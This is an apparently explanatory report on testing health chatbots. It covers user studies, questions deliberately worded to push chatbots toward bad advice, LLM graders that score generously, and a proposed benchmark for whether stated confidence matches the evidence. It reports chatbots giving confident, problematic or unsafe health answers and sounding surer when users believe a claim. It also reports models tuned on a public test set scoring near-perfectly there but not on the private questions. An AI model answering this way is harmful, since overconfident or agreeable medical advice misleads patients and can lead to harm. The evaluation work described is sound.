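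When given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% and 44.2% of the time, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do and worse at naming a relevant condition.

Some of the loss happened during the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. The rest happened when people chose among the conditions the models suggested. The models suggested about two per conversation, only a third of them correct, and people were barely better than chance at picking the right ones. One person explained a choice by saying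 the AI "seemed pretty confident".

In a trial that Wu and colleagues ran with 101 US physicians, access to GPT-5.4 improved the physicians' treatment plans, but the physicians left out many of the model's appropriate recommendations.

Neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do using the models. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they found different scenarios hard than people did. This is a reason for caution about the pushback experiments, which used only simulated patients.

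The models in this study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The participants were also acting out a scenario, so they had no long-held belief to defend. Some still narrowed the conversation with questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which can lead a model to discuss stress and miss a brain haemorrhage.

### Questions designed to bring out bad answers

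The *BMJ Open* study that found half of chatbots' answers problematic focused much more directly on lay claims. The researchers based their questions on common health queries and popular misinformation, and worded them to push the chatbots towards bad advice. Two experts in each subject rated the answers, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Generative artificial intelligence driven chatbots and medical misinformation* (2026).

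Of the 250 answers, 30% were "somewhat problematic" and 20% "highly problematic", meaning they could plausibly lead someone to an ineffective treatment or to harm. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. BMJ Group explains that these questions typically asked for a list, while closed ones often had a single correct answer. Someone who asks for a list may be assuming that there is something to put on it. For example, a chatbot can't list the clinics that offer the best stem-cell treatment for autism without implying that such a treatment exists.

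The researchers acknowledge that their wording may have made bad answers look more common than they are. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* reports that Draelos and colleagues studied patients' requests for medical advice and found problematic answers at rates from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama. Between 5% and 13% were unsafe. The two studies used different definitions, so the gap between their results doesn't measure the effect of the wording.

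The chatbots in the *BMJ Open* study sounded confident almost throughout, gave few caveats and refused only two questions. The raters checked whether an answer gave scientific and unscientific claims equal standing, which is close to checking whether it weighed the evidence. But an answer can misjudge the evidence in other ways, for example by stating the right conclusion with far too much confidence.

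### When a model marks the answers

Language models graded most of the answers in these tests, because having physicians read thousands of them would be too slow and expensive. The models seem to grade well when they have a narrow question to answer. On MedRedFlag, GPT-5's yes-or-no judgements matched physicians' 93% of the time, and using Claude as the judge instead changed the results by less than four points on average. NOHARM's grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

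Small differences between graders can add up. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemma 4 as the HealthBench grader for one OpenAI model. The model's score rose by 6.9 points on the full test and 11.6 on the hardest questions, but fell by 6.4 on a subset of criteria that several physicians had approved. Gemma agreed with physicians slightly more than the physicians agreed with each other. A grader can therefore look accurate on individual criteria and still be consistently generous, which raises total scores.

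Researchers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from every model's score. When Inspect Evals used a small OpenAI model as the grader, GPT-4o matched its published score of 32%, but o3 scored about 50% on a sample of conversations instead of 60%.

### Scoring confidence against the evidence

None of the tests of patients' questions described here measures whether an answer expresses as much confidence as the evidence supports. HealthBench comes closest, with a theme for responding under uncertainty that covers about a fifth of its conversations. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) awards points for stating the certainty of the evidence correctly and deducts them for overclaiming, but it tests systems that summarise research for professionals. Its scoring criteria are still the author's drafts, which physicians are reviewing.

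A test for patients' questions would need a set of claims that expert panels have already graded, from high to very low certainty. The 346 panel-graded claims that Tayebi Arasteh collected could be a starting point. The test should score the direction of the evidence separately from its certainty, because there can be strong evidence that something has no effect. For example, a good answer to whether the MMR vaccine causes autism is a firm "no".

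Each claim should appear as a neutral question, a question from a confident believer and a question from a confident doubter, all with the same medical facts. Ordinary readers who don't know the grade would rate how sure each answer sounds. The invented example below covers claims that the evidence supports and uses a scale from 1 (very unsure) to 4 (very sure).

| Certainty of the evidence | Neutral question | Confident believer | A model that always says "may" |
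|---|---|---|---|
| High (4) | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Moderate (3) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Low (2) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Very low (1) | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Average distance from the evidence | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 |

The model sounds slightly too sure about the weaker claims when the question is neutral. It sounds 0.75 points surer on average when the user believes the claim, and because the evidence is the same, this rise measures the effect of the user's confidence. The average distance can't be the only score, because a model that says "may" about everything scores better than the first model does with a believing user, yet its answers are useless because they sound the same for a proven treatment and a hopeless one. The test should also report how much surer a model sounds as the evidence gets stronger.

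The set would need regular updates as new trials change the grades. Some questions should also stay private. Wu and colleagues showed why by training two models on the public part of NOHARM. Both then did almost perfectly on the public questions but not on the private ones.

The readers should also say what they would do after reading each answer. Bean and colleagues found that people often failed to use correct information from a chatbot, so readers might overlook words like "probably" and "may". If they treated both words as "yes", a chatbot would have to explain weak evidence another way, for instance by saying how many people the trials included and what the trials couldn't rule out.
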